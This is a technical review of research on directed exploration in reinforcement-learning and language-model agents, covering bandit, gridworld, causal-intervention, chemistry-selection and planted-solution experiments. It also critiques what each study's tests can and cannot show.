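Suppose a probe finds a quantity that is high for an unfamiliar machine the agent hasn't tried, but low for a coin machine and for a machine known to always pay 0.5. The same probe fails on an untrained copy of the network. Suppose also that lowering this quantity makes the agent leave the unfamiliar machine alone, and raising it for the 0.5 machine makes the agent try that one. Random edits of the same size have neither effect, and the edited agent still plays competently when nothing is unknown. Noise or a preference for one side would then be a poor explanation for the agent's costly pulls. If the edits work with ten pulls left but not on the last pull, the agent also takes into account how many pulls remain.

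If an experimenter can read an uncertainty estimate from the network but can't change the agent's choices by editing it, whether the agent uses uncertainty to explore remains an open question. It also remains open if the edit makes every choice more variable or stops the agent from playing properly. A failed edit is hard to interpret because the network may store the same quantity in several places. The experimenter can test the method by editing a quantity that should certainly affect choices, such as the agent's estimate of the known machine's expected payout. If lowering that estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the softmax agent's rate of pulling the unfamiliar machine from 27% to 73%, the method works on that network, and it is then more informative if editing uncertainty doesn't change exploration. Even so, a trained habit can count as directed exploration without any separate estimate of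 uncertainty, so failing to find one wouldn't overturn clear behavioural evidence.

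## What the tests show in agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning

Three studies of agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning are relevant to whether exploration is directed, but none used all the tests described so far. In August 2025, Rentschler and Roberts asked whether exploration appears when training gives no incentive for it. Binz and Schulz had earlier limited an agent's complexity and fitted choice curves to its behaviour (*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*). Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues let agents choose their own experiments on small causal systems (*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

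| Test | Rentschler and Roberts | Binz and Schulz | Dasgupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted choice curve | No | Yes | No |
| Same situation repeated | Only with a different random history each time | No | No |
| Nothing to learn (coin machine) | No | No | No |
| Unknown moved to another option | No | Yes | No |
| Horizon changed, weights fixed | No | Yes | No |
| Uncertainty read or edited inside the network | No | No | No |

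### Three machines and no bonus

Rentschler and Roberts built their agent from Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model with about three billion parameters. Because they trained it on random play with no exploration bonus, a leftover bonus can't explain its choices. Before each test, they filled its context with more random play, then let it choose among three machines whose payout rates changed after a random number of episodes.

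The scores below run from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect knowledge. The last column is a rough calculation for an ideal greedy learner.

| Mean episodes before the rates change | Epsilon-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained agent (95% interval) | Ideal greedy learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 ± 0.055 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 ± 0.064 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 ± 0.082 | 0.3 |
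| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 ± 0.130 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that each episode is a single pull and that a payout rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which the paper doesn't specify. The greedy learner's first pull earns 0.5 on average. If the machine pays, the learner's estimate for it rises to 2/3 and the learner stays. Otherwise it moves to an untried machine, with an estimate of 1/2. Its second pull earns an average of (2/3 + 1/2)/2, or about 0.58. A player who knew all three rates would earn 0.75, the average value of the highest rate, so the learner's second pull closes a third of the gap between random and perfect play. Its third pull closes half. Thompson sampling closes only a ninth of the gap on its second pull, because after a payout it switches machines half of the time.

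The trained agent beat Thompson sampling, but so would a greedy learner, which never gives up immediate reward. The agent's scores are within about 0.05 of the greedy learner's in every row, and both fall in the same way as the rates change more often. Rentschler and Roberts interpret that fall as exploration disappearing, but the greedy learner's scores fall even though it never explores.

The memory results are also mostly consistent with a greedy learner, which needs to remember what each machine has paid. When the rates lasted 30 episodes on average, the agent scored 0.574 with a context of 128 tokens, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. Its score with 256 tokens is harder to explain this way. It was 0.792 ± 0.054, higher than with the full 1,024 and probably a little higher than a greedy learner could manage. This may be a sign of directed exploration, because an agent that sometimes gave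 up reward to learn about a machine could do better than the greedy learner. But this result comes from a single setting, and the greedy learner's score is only approximate.

Total reward is a poor measure of exploration here. All three machines look equally good at the start, so the agent gives up no expected reward by trying any of them. A pull is costly only when the evidence favours one machine and the agent chooses another. In the bandit task, Rentschler and Roberts relied on scores and one measure of how varied the agent's choices were. They could have counted the costly pulls and checked whether those went to the machine the agent knew least about.

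### Pseudo-Thompson sampling

That measure comes from the version of the agent trained to ignore reward from later episodes. That version's score barely changed, and the paper proposes a mechanism it calls pseudo-Thompson sampling to explain why.

When training ignores later episodes, the network learns to estimate the immediate reward of each action. If each estimate were a random draw from the plausible rewards for that action, choosing the action with the highest estimate would amount to Thompson sampling. Networks trained this way normally approximate the average reward, so their estimates shouldn't behave like random draws. But Rentschler and Roberts cite evidence that transformers, the networks behind language models, can produce outputs that vary with the details of their context much as random samples would.

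To test whether the agent can produce something like random samples, the researchers ran it repeatedly on machines with the same payout rates, each time after different random play. Its choices varied a lot at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. The researchers take this to show that the agent can produce such samples.

The greedy learner would show the same pattern, however, if irrelevant details of its context shifted its estimates slightly. The three estimates are nearly equal at first, so a tiny shift decides which machine it pulls. After a few payouts one machine is clearly ahead, and such shifts no longer change the choice. Because the experiment varies irrelevant details instead of repeating a situation exactly, it can show that the agent's early choices are arbitrary, but not that their variability follows the agent's uncertainty, as it would in Thompson sampling.

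To be a Thompson sampler, the agent would also have to draw a plausible average payout for each action. Rentschler and Roberts instead describe a sample from the rewards an action is likely to bring. Suppose an agent knows that one machine pays 90% of the time and another 60%. If it drew a single payout for each and broke ties at random, it would pick the better machine only 65% of the time, however long it played. The trained agent's growing consistency is evidence against it drawing single payouts in this way.

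A more informative test would be the comparison from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, in which two inferior machines have the same estimated reward but one has been tried less. If the agent picked the less-tested machine more often, that would show that its variability depends on its uncertainty.

Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that pseudo-Thompson sampling is a conjecture. The result it is meant to explain weakens their broader claim whether or not the conjecture is right. An agent with no training incentive to value later reward did about as well as one that had such an incentive, so the original agent's bandit score can't show that it gives up reward now for information it will use later. If the conjecture is right, the exploration still counts as directed, because it depends on what the agent doesn't know. But it would come from uncertainty about the current payout, not from any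 value the agent places on reducing that uncertainty.

### The gridworld and the walls

Later reward mattered more in Frozen Lake, a gridworld where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The reward for reaching the goal was 1/t, where t is the number of steps taken, so every wasted step reduced the reward. The agent scored 0.408 when training excluded reward from later episodes and 0.670 when training included it. Based on the reported intervals, the difference is 0.26, give or take about 0.12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

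This fits an agent that looks around early to find a better route for later. But the change in training also altered the values the network had to learn, and it may have learned one set better than the other for reasons unrelated to exploration. An experimenter could check by showing the trained agent where the goal and the holes are. If the agent was taking early detours to gather information, it should then stop taking them.

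Rentschler and Roberts also recorded where the agent went over ten trials on a single map. It spent about 9% of its time steps in holes in the first three episodes, but only 0.2% from the eighth episode on. It never reached the goal in the first three episodes but reached it regularly later. The agent was therefore using what it had learned earlier. The area it visited also spread outwards from its starting point, though this happens in a random walk too.

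The map also shows many costly steps that taught the agent nothing. From the eighth episode on, it spent 73% of its time on the starting square and the one below it, both next to the outer wall, compared with about a third for an agent taking the shortest route. Rentschler and Roberts describe walking into walls as the most significant failure. The first bump might tell an agent where the wall is, but later bumps reveal nothing new while the agent remembers the first. Those later bumps are undirected, even though the agent had learned to avoid the holes.

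In some trials the agent never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. Stopping may have been sensible if the route was already short, but otherwise the agent missed a chance to look for a faster one. The score averages these cases, so an agent that searches well in half its trials and bumps into walls in the rest could score the same as one that does moderately well in all of them.

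### Agents with a limit on complexity

Binz and Schulz identified their agents' strategies from individual choices instead of total reward. They wanted to know whether the mixture of random and directed exploration seen in people could come from making the best use of limited resources. They trained recurrent networks to maximise reward over many bandit games, subject to a limit on each network's description length, which is the amount of information needed to store its weights:

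maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to KL[q(W) ‖ p(W)] ≤ C

Here rₜ is the reward on pull t, and q(W) is a learned probability distribution from which the network's weights W are drawn. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and a fixed starting distribution p. The limit C is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A network with a low limit can't store its weights precisely, so it has to play well despite noisy weights. The training loss contained no entropy bonus.

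Each game in the first set had two machines and ten pulls. Binz and Schulz trained networks with limits from 1 to 10,000 nats, then fitted Gershman's regression to their choices. With limits of up to 100 nats, only the value difference had much influence, with an average weight of about 0.15. At that weight, a network picks a machine that looks 5 points better 77% of the time, whatever its uncertainty. Above 100 nats, the weight on the term associated with Thompson sampling kept rising up to the highest limit. From 1,000 nats, a small uncertainty bonus also appeared, with an average weight of 0.23. At that weight, if two machines look equally good but the network's uncertainty about one is a point higher, it picks the more uncertain machine 59% of the time.

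Networks trained only for reward produced undirected exploration when they were simple and uncertainty-driven exploration when they were more complex. The regression can't identify the source of the simple networks' noise, which may be the final choice of action or the imprecise weights. An experimenter could separate the two by drawing one set of weights, keeping it fixed and repeating the same game many times. The small bonus may also have another explanation, because the networks chose freely on every pull and a habit of alternating between machines would produce a similar regression weight.

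Binz and Schulz addressed the second problem by training networks on the Horizon Task, which includes forced pulls. They trained networks with 100 different limits and treated each network as a subject. Comparing the task's two horizons is also close to the last-pull edit, since the weights stay fixed while the number of remaining choices changes. The less-known machine can be on either side, so a preference for one side can't produce the result.

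The networks chose the less-known machine more often when they had six choices left (F = 56.5, p < 0.001). This is the clearest sign of directed exploration in the three studies, since the expected immediate reward was the same at both horizons. The horizon effect was also larger in networks with a higher limit (p < 0.001). A learned rule such as "if the game is long, prefer the machine with fewer pulls" would produce the horizon effect and could still count as directed.

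Without a coin machine, it isn't clear whether the networks would drop this preference when they could learn nothing from the less-known machine. Adding one to the training games should be fairly easy. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) makes a similar point about Lange and Sprekeler's study, in which the researchers only had to change the environment and rerun the training.

When the networks knew equally much about both machines, they also chose the worse-looking one slightly more often in long games than in short ones (F = 6.8, p = 0.01). Binz and Schulz describe both this increase and the one in directed exploration as beneficial, but it is hard to see how this one helps, because the worse-looking machine offers no extra information here. The effect was small and, unlike the increase in directed exploration, didn't depend on the complexity limit. It looks more like a weaker response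 to reward in long games.

In another experiment, some networks kept making losing choices because they misjudged the options' value, not because of noise or a search for information. In the Iowa Gambling Task, two options always pay 100 but sometimes carry a large penalty, for an average loss of 25 per choice. The other two always pay 50 with smaller penalties, for an average gain of 25. Networks with a high limit learned to prefer the options that paid 50, while networks with a low enough limit mostly chose the losing ones. Binz and Schulz explain that the steady payment is easier to estimate than the irregular penalty, so a very simple network relies on the payment and ignores the penalty. An observer could mistake its choices for continued investigation of the risky options.

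### Agents that choose their own experiments

Dasgupta and colleagues gave agents a more explicit opportunity to gather information. Each game used a new system of five variables, some of which influenced others, and one of the five was always hidden. For four steps, the agent could set any visible variable to 5 and observe what happened to the rest. In the final step, the game set a randomly chosen visible variable to −5, and the agent picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Picking at random earned −1.25 on average, while avoiding the variable that the game had set was enough to earn about 0.

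They compared agents that chose their own experiments with agents whose experiments were random. They trained eight copies of each and tested them, with fixed weights, on 408 systems whose structures had not appeared in training. The agents that chose earned significantly more. *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies*, a workshop paper by the same group (Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2019), gives a better sense of how large the advantage is. When agents could set variables themselves, those that chose their experiments scored almost the maximum. When they could only ask to see cases in which a variable happened to equal 5, choosing helped "slightly but significantly" (p = 0.003).

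The agents clearly used what they learned. Those limited to observed cases beat the best possible strategy based on correlations alone (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵). Those that could set variables did better than the observation-only agents when a hidden variable had made the correlations misleading (p = 10⁻⁵). But using what was learned is only one condition for directed exploration, and these experiments provide less evidence about why the agents chose their interventions.

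A fixed sweep, in which an agent sets each variable once and always in the same order, could explain the agents' advantage over random experiments. There were four visible variables and four steps, so a sweep covers every variable. Dasgupta and colleagues chose this length because working out the system generally takes one intervention on each variable. Four random interventions cover only 2.7 variables on average, and they miss the variable used in the final step 32% of the time.

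Missing that variable matters because of a shortcut that the workshop paper points out. Setting a variable to −5 gives roughly the negatives of the values produced by setting it to 5. If setting variable A to 5 raised B and lowered C, then setting A to −5 will lower B and raise C, so the agent should pick C. An agent could therefore sweep through the variables, remember the results and reverse their signs. In a further experiment with nonlinear systems, where this exact shortcut wasn't available, choosing experiments still beat running random ones, but a sweep would again have collected more useful data.

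The agent also gave up no reward by experimenting, because it earned none during the first four steps whichever variable it set. The study therefore shows that training can produce useful data collection, but not that an agent will give up reward for it. One way to test this would be to subtract a small amount of reward for each intervention, let the agent do nothing without penalty, and tell it at the start which variable the game will set. A directed agent should accept the penalty to test that variable once, or perhaps twice to reduce the noise, and then stop, while a sweeping agent would test all four.

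Some of the agents' choices may also have been random noise left over from training. Dasgupta and colleagues reduced the entropy bonus from 0.25 to zero during training, but they also reduced the learning rate to zero. By the time the bonus was almost gone, the network could barely change, so training had little chance to remove the randomness the bonus had encouraged. The comparison uses only the final reward, so it can't show how much of that randomness remained.

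The agents also had an unusual advantage because they could run each experiment with a single built-in action. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents*, notes that an agent in a physical environment doesn't normally have an "intervene on X" action, and would do better to learn which sequences of actions have that effect. He used meta-reinforcement learning in such a setting and reports that the agent learned relationships that carried over to tasks where it could only observe. An experiment that takes several steps, each of which could have earned reward, would be a better test of whether an agent seeks information, because the agent has to give up possible reward to run it.

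## What the tests show in language model agents

A language model agent often writes out its reasons before it acts. In the two-machine example, it might write that it wants to find out what the unfamiliar machine pays, and then pull it. This statement alone doesn't show that the agent is seeking information, but an experimenter can check it against the agent's choices. If the agent gives the same reason for pulling a machine it knows to be a coin machine, the reason is poor evidence of why it pulls.

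Whether an agent explores more when it mentions exploration matters more than how often it mentions it. Suppose an agent writes about exploring in 90% of the games in which it pulls the unfamiliar machine and in 90% of the games in which it doesn't. The agent sounds curious, but its stated reasons don't help predict its choice.

At a temperature above zero, the reasons an agent writes are also partly random. Resampling from a copied state can show whether the agent's choice depends on which reason it happened to write.

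### Choosing laboratory experiments

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (September 2026) has the most detailed comparison of stated and actual exploration. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) chose experiments from seven datasets of chemical reactions, proteins, peptides and materials. The results were already known, so the researchers could look each one up. In one task, the model searched for the best combination of base, ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), solvent, temperature and concentration. It picked five combinations in each of ten rounds, so it could test only 50 of the 1,728 possible combinations.

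The researchers scored the choices with an extension of Gershman's choice-curve regression. A statistical model, refitted after each round, gave every untested candidate x a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). They then fitted the weights v and u in

P(x) ∝ exp(v μ(x) + u σ(x))

A positive u means the agent favours uncertain candidates. The same formula was fitted to six reference strategies. The first three were greedy choice, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.05, and Thompson sampling. The fourth, upper confidence bound, adds an uncertainty bonus with θ = 2. The fifth, expected improvement, favours candidates likely to beat the best result so far by a wide margin. The sixth, directed evolution, changes one randomly chosen component of the best candidate so far.

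The models that reasoned before choosing favoured uncertain candidates less than any strategy that uses predictions did. When they saw the real chemical names, their fitted u was about −3. At that weight, if a candidate becomes one standard deviation more uncertain and its predicted value stays the same, its odds of selection are divided by about 20. Models with reasoning turned off scored no higher than directed evolution.

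A model can get a negative weight without recognising uncertainty and avoiding it. Directed evolution, for example, ignores uncertainty but always picks a close neighbour of something already tested, where the statistical model's uncertainty is fairly low. The language models also stayed near their earlier choices, which the researchers call "context-stickiness". A positive weight would have been ambiguous too, because the score depended partly on the best result found so far. An uncertain candidate could raise the score directly by turning out well, even in the last round. None of the datasets included anything like a coin machine to separate seeking information from seeking a good result.

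### What the models wrote

The researchers used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to label the agent's reasoning. It labeled 92% of 11,081 traces as mentioning exploration and gave each trace an intent score from 0 (exploiting) to 1 (exploring). The researchers compared these scores with three measures of what the agent then did. Novelty is how much a candidate differs from the most similar one already tested. Rarity is how seldom the agent has used the candidate's components. Coverage gain is how many components the agent tries for the first time. All three tend to fall as a search goes on, so the researchers corrected for the round.

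They also tested agents with a tool that fitted a statistical model to the results and ranked the candidates. The agent chose whether to rank them by predicted value, upper confidence bound or expected improvement. In a further version, they removed the list of past results from the prompt, so the agent could learn from them only through the tool.

| Agent | Preference for uncertain candidates | Correlation between stated intent and actual exploration |
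|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Below every strategy that uses predictions | About zero for novelty and rarity, weakly positive for coverage gain |
| Reasoning and tool | About halfway to the strategies that seek uncertainty | Positive for all three |
| Reasoning and tool, no history | About the same as Thompson sampling | More strongly positive |

Removing the history also meant turning off a filter that let the agent exclude candidates from the tool's rankings, so the researchers tested the two changes separately on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. When the prompts hid the chemistry completely, removing the history was the main cause of the rise in u. Removing only the history raised u by between 0.43 and 1.27, while removing only the filter raised it by between 0.04 and 0.48.

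Some of the added exploration may come from the tool rather than the agent. An agent that can't see past results has little to guide it except the tool's rankings, and two of the three ranking methods favour uncertain candidates. An experimenter could check this by offering only the greedy ranking, with and without the history. The extra exploration didn't clearly change performance, so it wouldn't have shown up in scores alone.

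### Whether the stated intent governs the choice

The researchers conclude that the models sincerely intend to explore but can't identify which candidates they would learn most from. Alternatively, the models may write about exploring because such text suits the task, while something else determines their choices. Both explanations predict a correlation near zero between stated intent and actual exploration.

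To show that the models act on their intentions, the researchers split the models' reasoning into separate hypotheses, such as that an untested solvent might work well. For 94% of the exploratory hypotheses, the model's next batch included at least one component named in the hypothesis. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rate expected by chance. In the reaction task, there are only four solvents, so five combinations picked at random would include any particular one about 76% of the time. Hypotheses with several components are even easier to match by chance.

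The comparison with warnings is more convincing. Depending on the model and prompt, the models selected roughly 65% to 88% of the components they had described as worth exploring, but only about 8% to 26% of those they had advised against. The reasoning therefore predicts which components a model picks. But a wish to learn may not be why the model picked them, since a model can choose a solvent for some other reason and describe the choice as exploration.

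The results with the tool better support the researchers' interpretation. If the models wanted to explore but couldn't tell which candidates were uncertain, giving them that information should make their choices match their stated intent more closely, and it did. Scoring errors by GPT-5-mini probably don't explain the earlier lack of correlation, because its scores did correlate with exploration once the agents had the tool. But the tool could also have influenced the stated intent. An agent that receives a list ranked by upper confidence bound may describe its batch as exploratory because of the list.

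The researchers also added a sentence telling the models to consider every candidate and to reduce uncertainty for later rounds. None of the three exploration measures changed significantly. They argue that instructions and rewards can correct a lack of intention but not a lack of ability, and they point to earlier bandit studies in which reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between what models knew and what they did. A failed instruction doesn't separate the readings, though. A model whose stated reasons don't govern its choices could also take up the instruction in its reasoning and choose as before. (The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one such instruction.)

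One of their examples is hard to explain as a lack of ability. In the reaction task, the best ligand was an obscure one, CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 described it as "unknown, high risk" and often as a possible "high-value exploration target", but then declined to use it. When the prompt gave the real names, the model chose this ligand in 5.6% of its selections and a much better-known one, X-Phos, in 63.3%. When the prompt hid the chemistry, the figures were 48.5% and 12.3%. GPT-5.4 had already identified an uncertain and potentially valuable option, so it didn't need a tool to find one. Perhaps it judged the risk too high, or perhaps it favored X-Phos because it was familiar.

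The tool narrowed the gap between what the model said and what it chose, so the lack of an uncertainty estimate probably explains part of that gap. To test whether the stated intent also matters, an experimenter would have to change it, for example by replacing a passage about exploring with one about exploiting, and see whether the model picks different candidates when everything else stays the same. Okcu and colleagues found that transplanted reasoning strongly affected a model's moves in a text grid, so stated reasons can shape choices in at least some tasks.

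Rahn and colleagues found that Mixtral explored poorly, and other bandit studies reported similar failures in GPT-4 and Gemma 2. The later study adds that models can describe exploration well and still explore little.

### Finding an answer and leaving it unused

Directed exploration also requires that an agent's later choices use what it learns. The models choosing experiments did use their results, if anything too much. A rational agent can't predict which way new evidence will change its beliefs, because if it could, it would already have changed them. But the beliefs that GPT-5-mini read from the models' reasoning changed predictably. They moved towards each new batch of results and then tended to move back.

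Agents can be much worse at using information they weren't looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, they put the solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, they added a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution.

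The table gives the percentage of runs in which the solution appeared in the agent's context, and the percentage in which the agent then did anything with it, such as opening the file. The version of Command A tested had extra training on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

| Benchmark | Model | Found the solution | Interacted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% |
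| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% |

Sampling noise doesn't explain the failure. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution about equally often at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the rate from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench, but on AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

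There is some evidence against the possibility that the agents noticed the solutions but thought it wrong to use them. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote after finding a solution they didn't use. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench Verified, more than 96% of these agents never mentioned the solution. This evidence has the same weakness as stated intentions, because a model trained not to copy answers might leave the file alone without saying why. However, gpt-oss-120b used the solution no more often when the file was called README.md, so the word "solution" in the name wasn't deterring it.

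The agents could use the solutions when a prompt drew their attention to them. On Terminal-Bench, asking gpt-oss-120b to consider whether anything it had just seen was relevant raised how often it used the solutions from 37% to 53%. Telling the model to look for the file and run it raised the rate to 95%.

These agents fail the requirement to use the answer only when they find something they weren't looking for. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b needed to message some of its user's contacts. It opened the list of commands, wrote down all the apps, including one called "solution", and went straight to the help page for the phone app. So it did use the list to find the app it needed. It may have opened the list for that purpose, or as a routine first step. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the researchers didn't compare these runs with ones in which the agent already knew the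 commands.

### Orderly data and informative data

How an agent collects data may be a better guide to what it is trying to learn than the reasons it gives. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to discover hidden equations. Each agent set the values of three to five variables, saw the output, and tried again until it proposed an equation. The researchers called a step strategic if it changed only one variable, and non-strategic if it changed several or repeated an earlier setting.

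Researchers labelled the steps of the best-performing small, medium and large models. With no guidance or worked examples, only 21.6% of the steps were strategic. The models always chose the most probable token, so the disorder in their steps didn't come from sampling. When the researchers told the models to change one variable at a time and guided them through the stages of an investigation, the share of strategic steps rose to 91.6%.

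The labels describe the data but don't show why the agent collected it. Repeating a setting teaches the agent nothing if it remembers the earlier result, because the equations always give the same output for the same settings. But changing two variables together can be the right choice. Suppose all the variables start at 0 and the hidden equation is A + B × C. Setting only B or only C to 1 changes nothing. Setting both to 1 reveals that they matter, although the researchers would call that step non-strategic. Conversely, an agent that changes one variable at a time because its instructions say so may be following a fixed sweep.

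Better data did not consistently help either. In a version without explicit hypotheses or worked examples, the researchers changed one variable at a time themselves and gave the agent the results. Qwen2.5-32B's success rate rose from 4.6% to 10.3%, but GPT-4o's fell from 21.8% to 16.7%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out the equation. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may be a poor guide to current models.

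Guiomar and colleagues separated these two skills in their game of finding the biased button, which 46 people and a range of newer models played. They calculated how often an ideal reasoner would name the right button after seeing the results of each player's presses. That rate's shortfall from perfect play is the sampling loss, which measures how uninformative the presses were. Any further shortfall in the player's own answers is the inference loss.

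Perfect play succeeds 67.8% of the time. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of buttons and 5.8 through their inferences. Models with extended reasoning lost more through their choice of buttons (5.1 points) than through their inferences (2.9). Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from inference by 10.9 points on average, but their losses from button choice by only 3.0. Some models lost points by choosing buttons that were temporarily unavailable, but extended reasoning still helped inference more than button choice when the researchers excluded games with invalid presses.

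Pressing a button in this game carries no penalty, and the best way to gather information is to keep pressing the button that currently seems most likely to be the biased one. Models with extended reasoning did this less often than people. They gathered too little information partly because they moved away from their best guess, whereas models in the laboratory tasks gathered too little because they stayed close to what they had already tried. Telling a model to explore more would therefore be poor advice in some tasks.

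### Training agents to explore when it helps

Indiscriminate exploration can lower an agent's success rate. *Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) tested agents carrying out tasks on a simulated Android phone. The agents were trained by four existing methods, each in three sizes. When they explored without any guide to when it was useful, their success rate fell in eight of the twelve cases.

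Their own method has the agent write an exploration plan and keep notes on what it has seen. A separately trained model then estimates how typical those notes and that plan are of successful attempts from the same situation. Write q(notes) for this estimate, leaving out the plan for simplicity. The exploration reward is

max{q(notes), γ² q(notes + new observation)}

where γ is a discount factor below 1. If γ is 0.95, a new observation increases the reward only if it raises the estimate by more than about 11%. An agent whose notes are already good enough therefore gains nothing from looking further.

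Hua and colleagues describe this as teaching agents to explore only when uncertainty is high, and report that it outperforms existing methods by 20% to 60%. The reward resembles the value of information, since it depends on how much an observation should help later. But it contains no direct measure of uncertainty, and an observation can raise the estimate even if the agent learns nothing from it. For example, the agent may open the right page on its way to finishing the task, and its notes will look more like those of a successful attempt because it has made progress.

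Higher success rates can't show whether the agents learned to look for missing information or learned a routine of exploring. To test this, an experimenter could write the missing information into the notes, which are ordinary text, just before the agent explores. An agent that was looking for that information should then go straight to the task, while one that had learned a routine would probably explore anyway.
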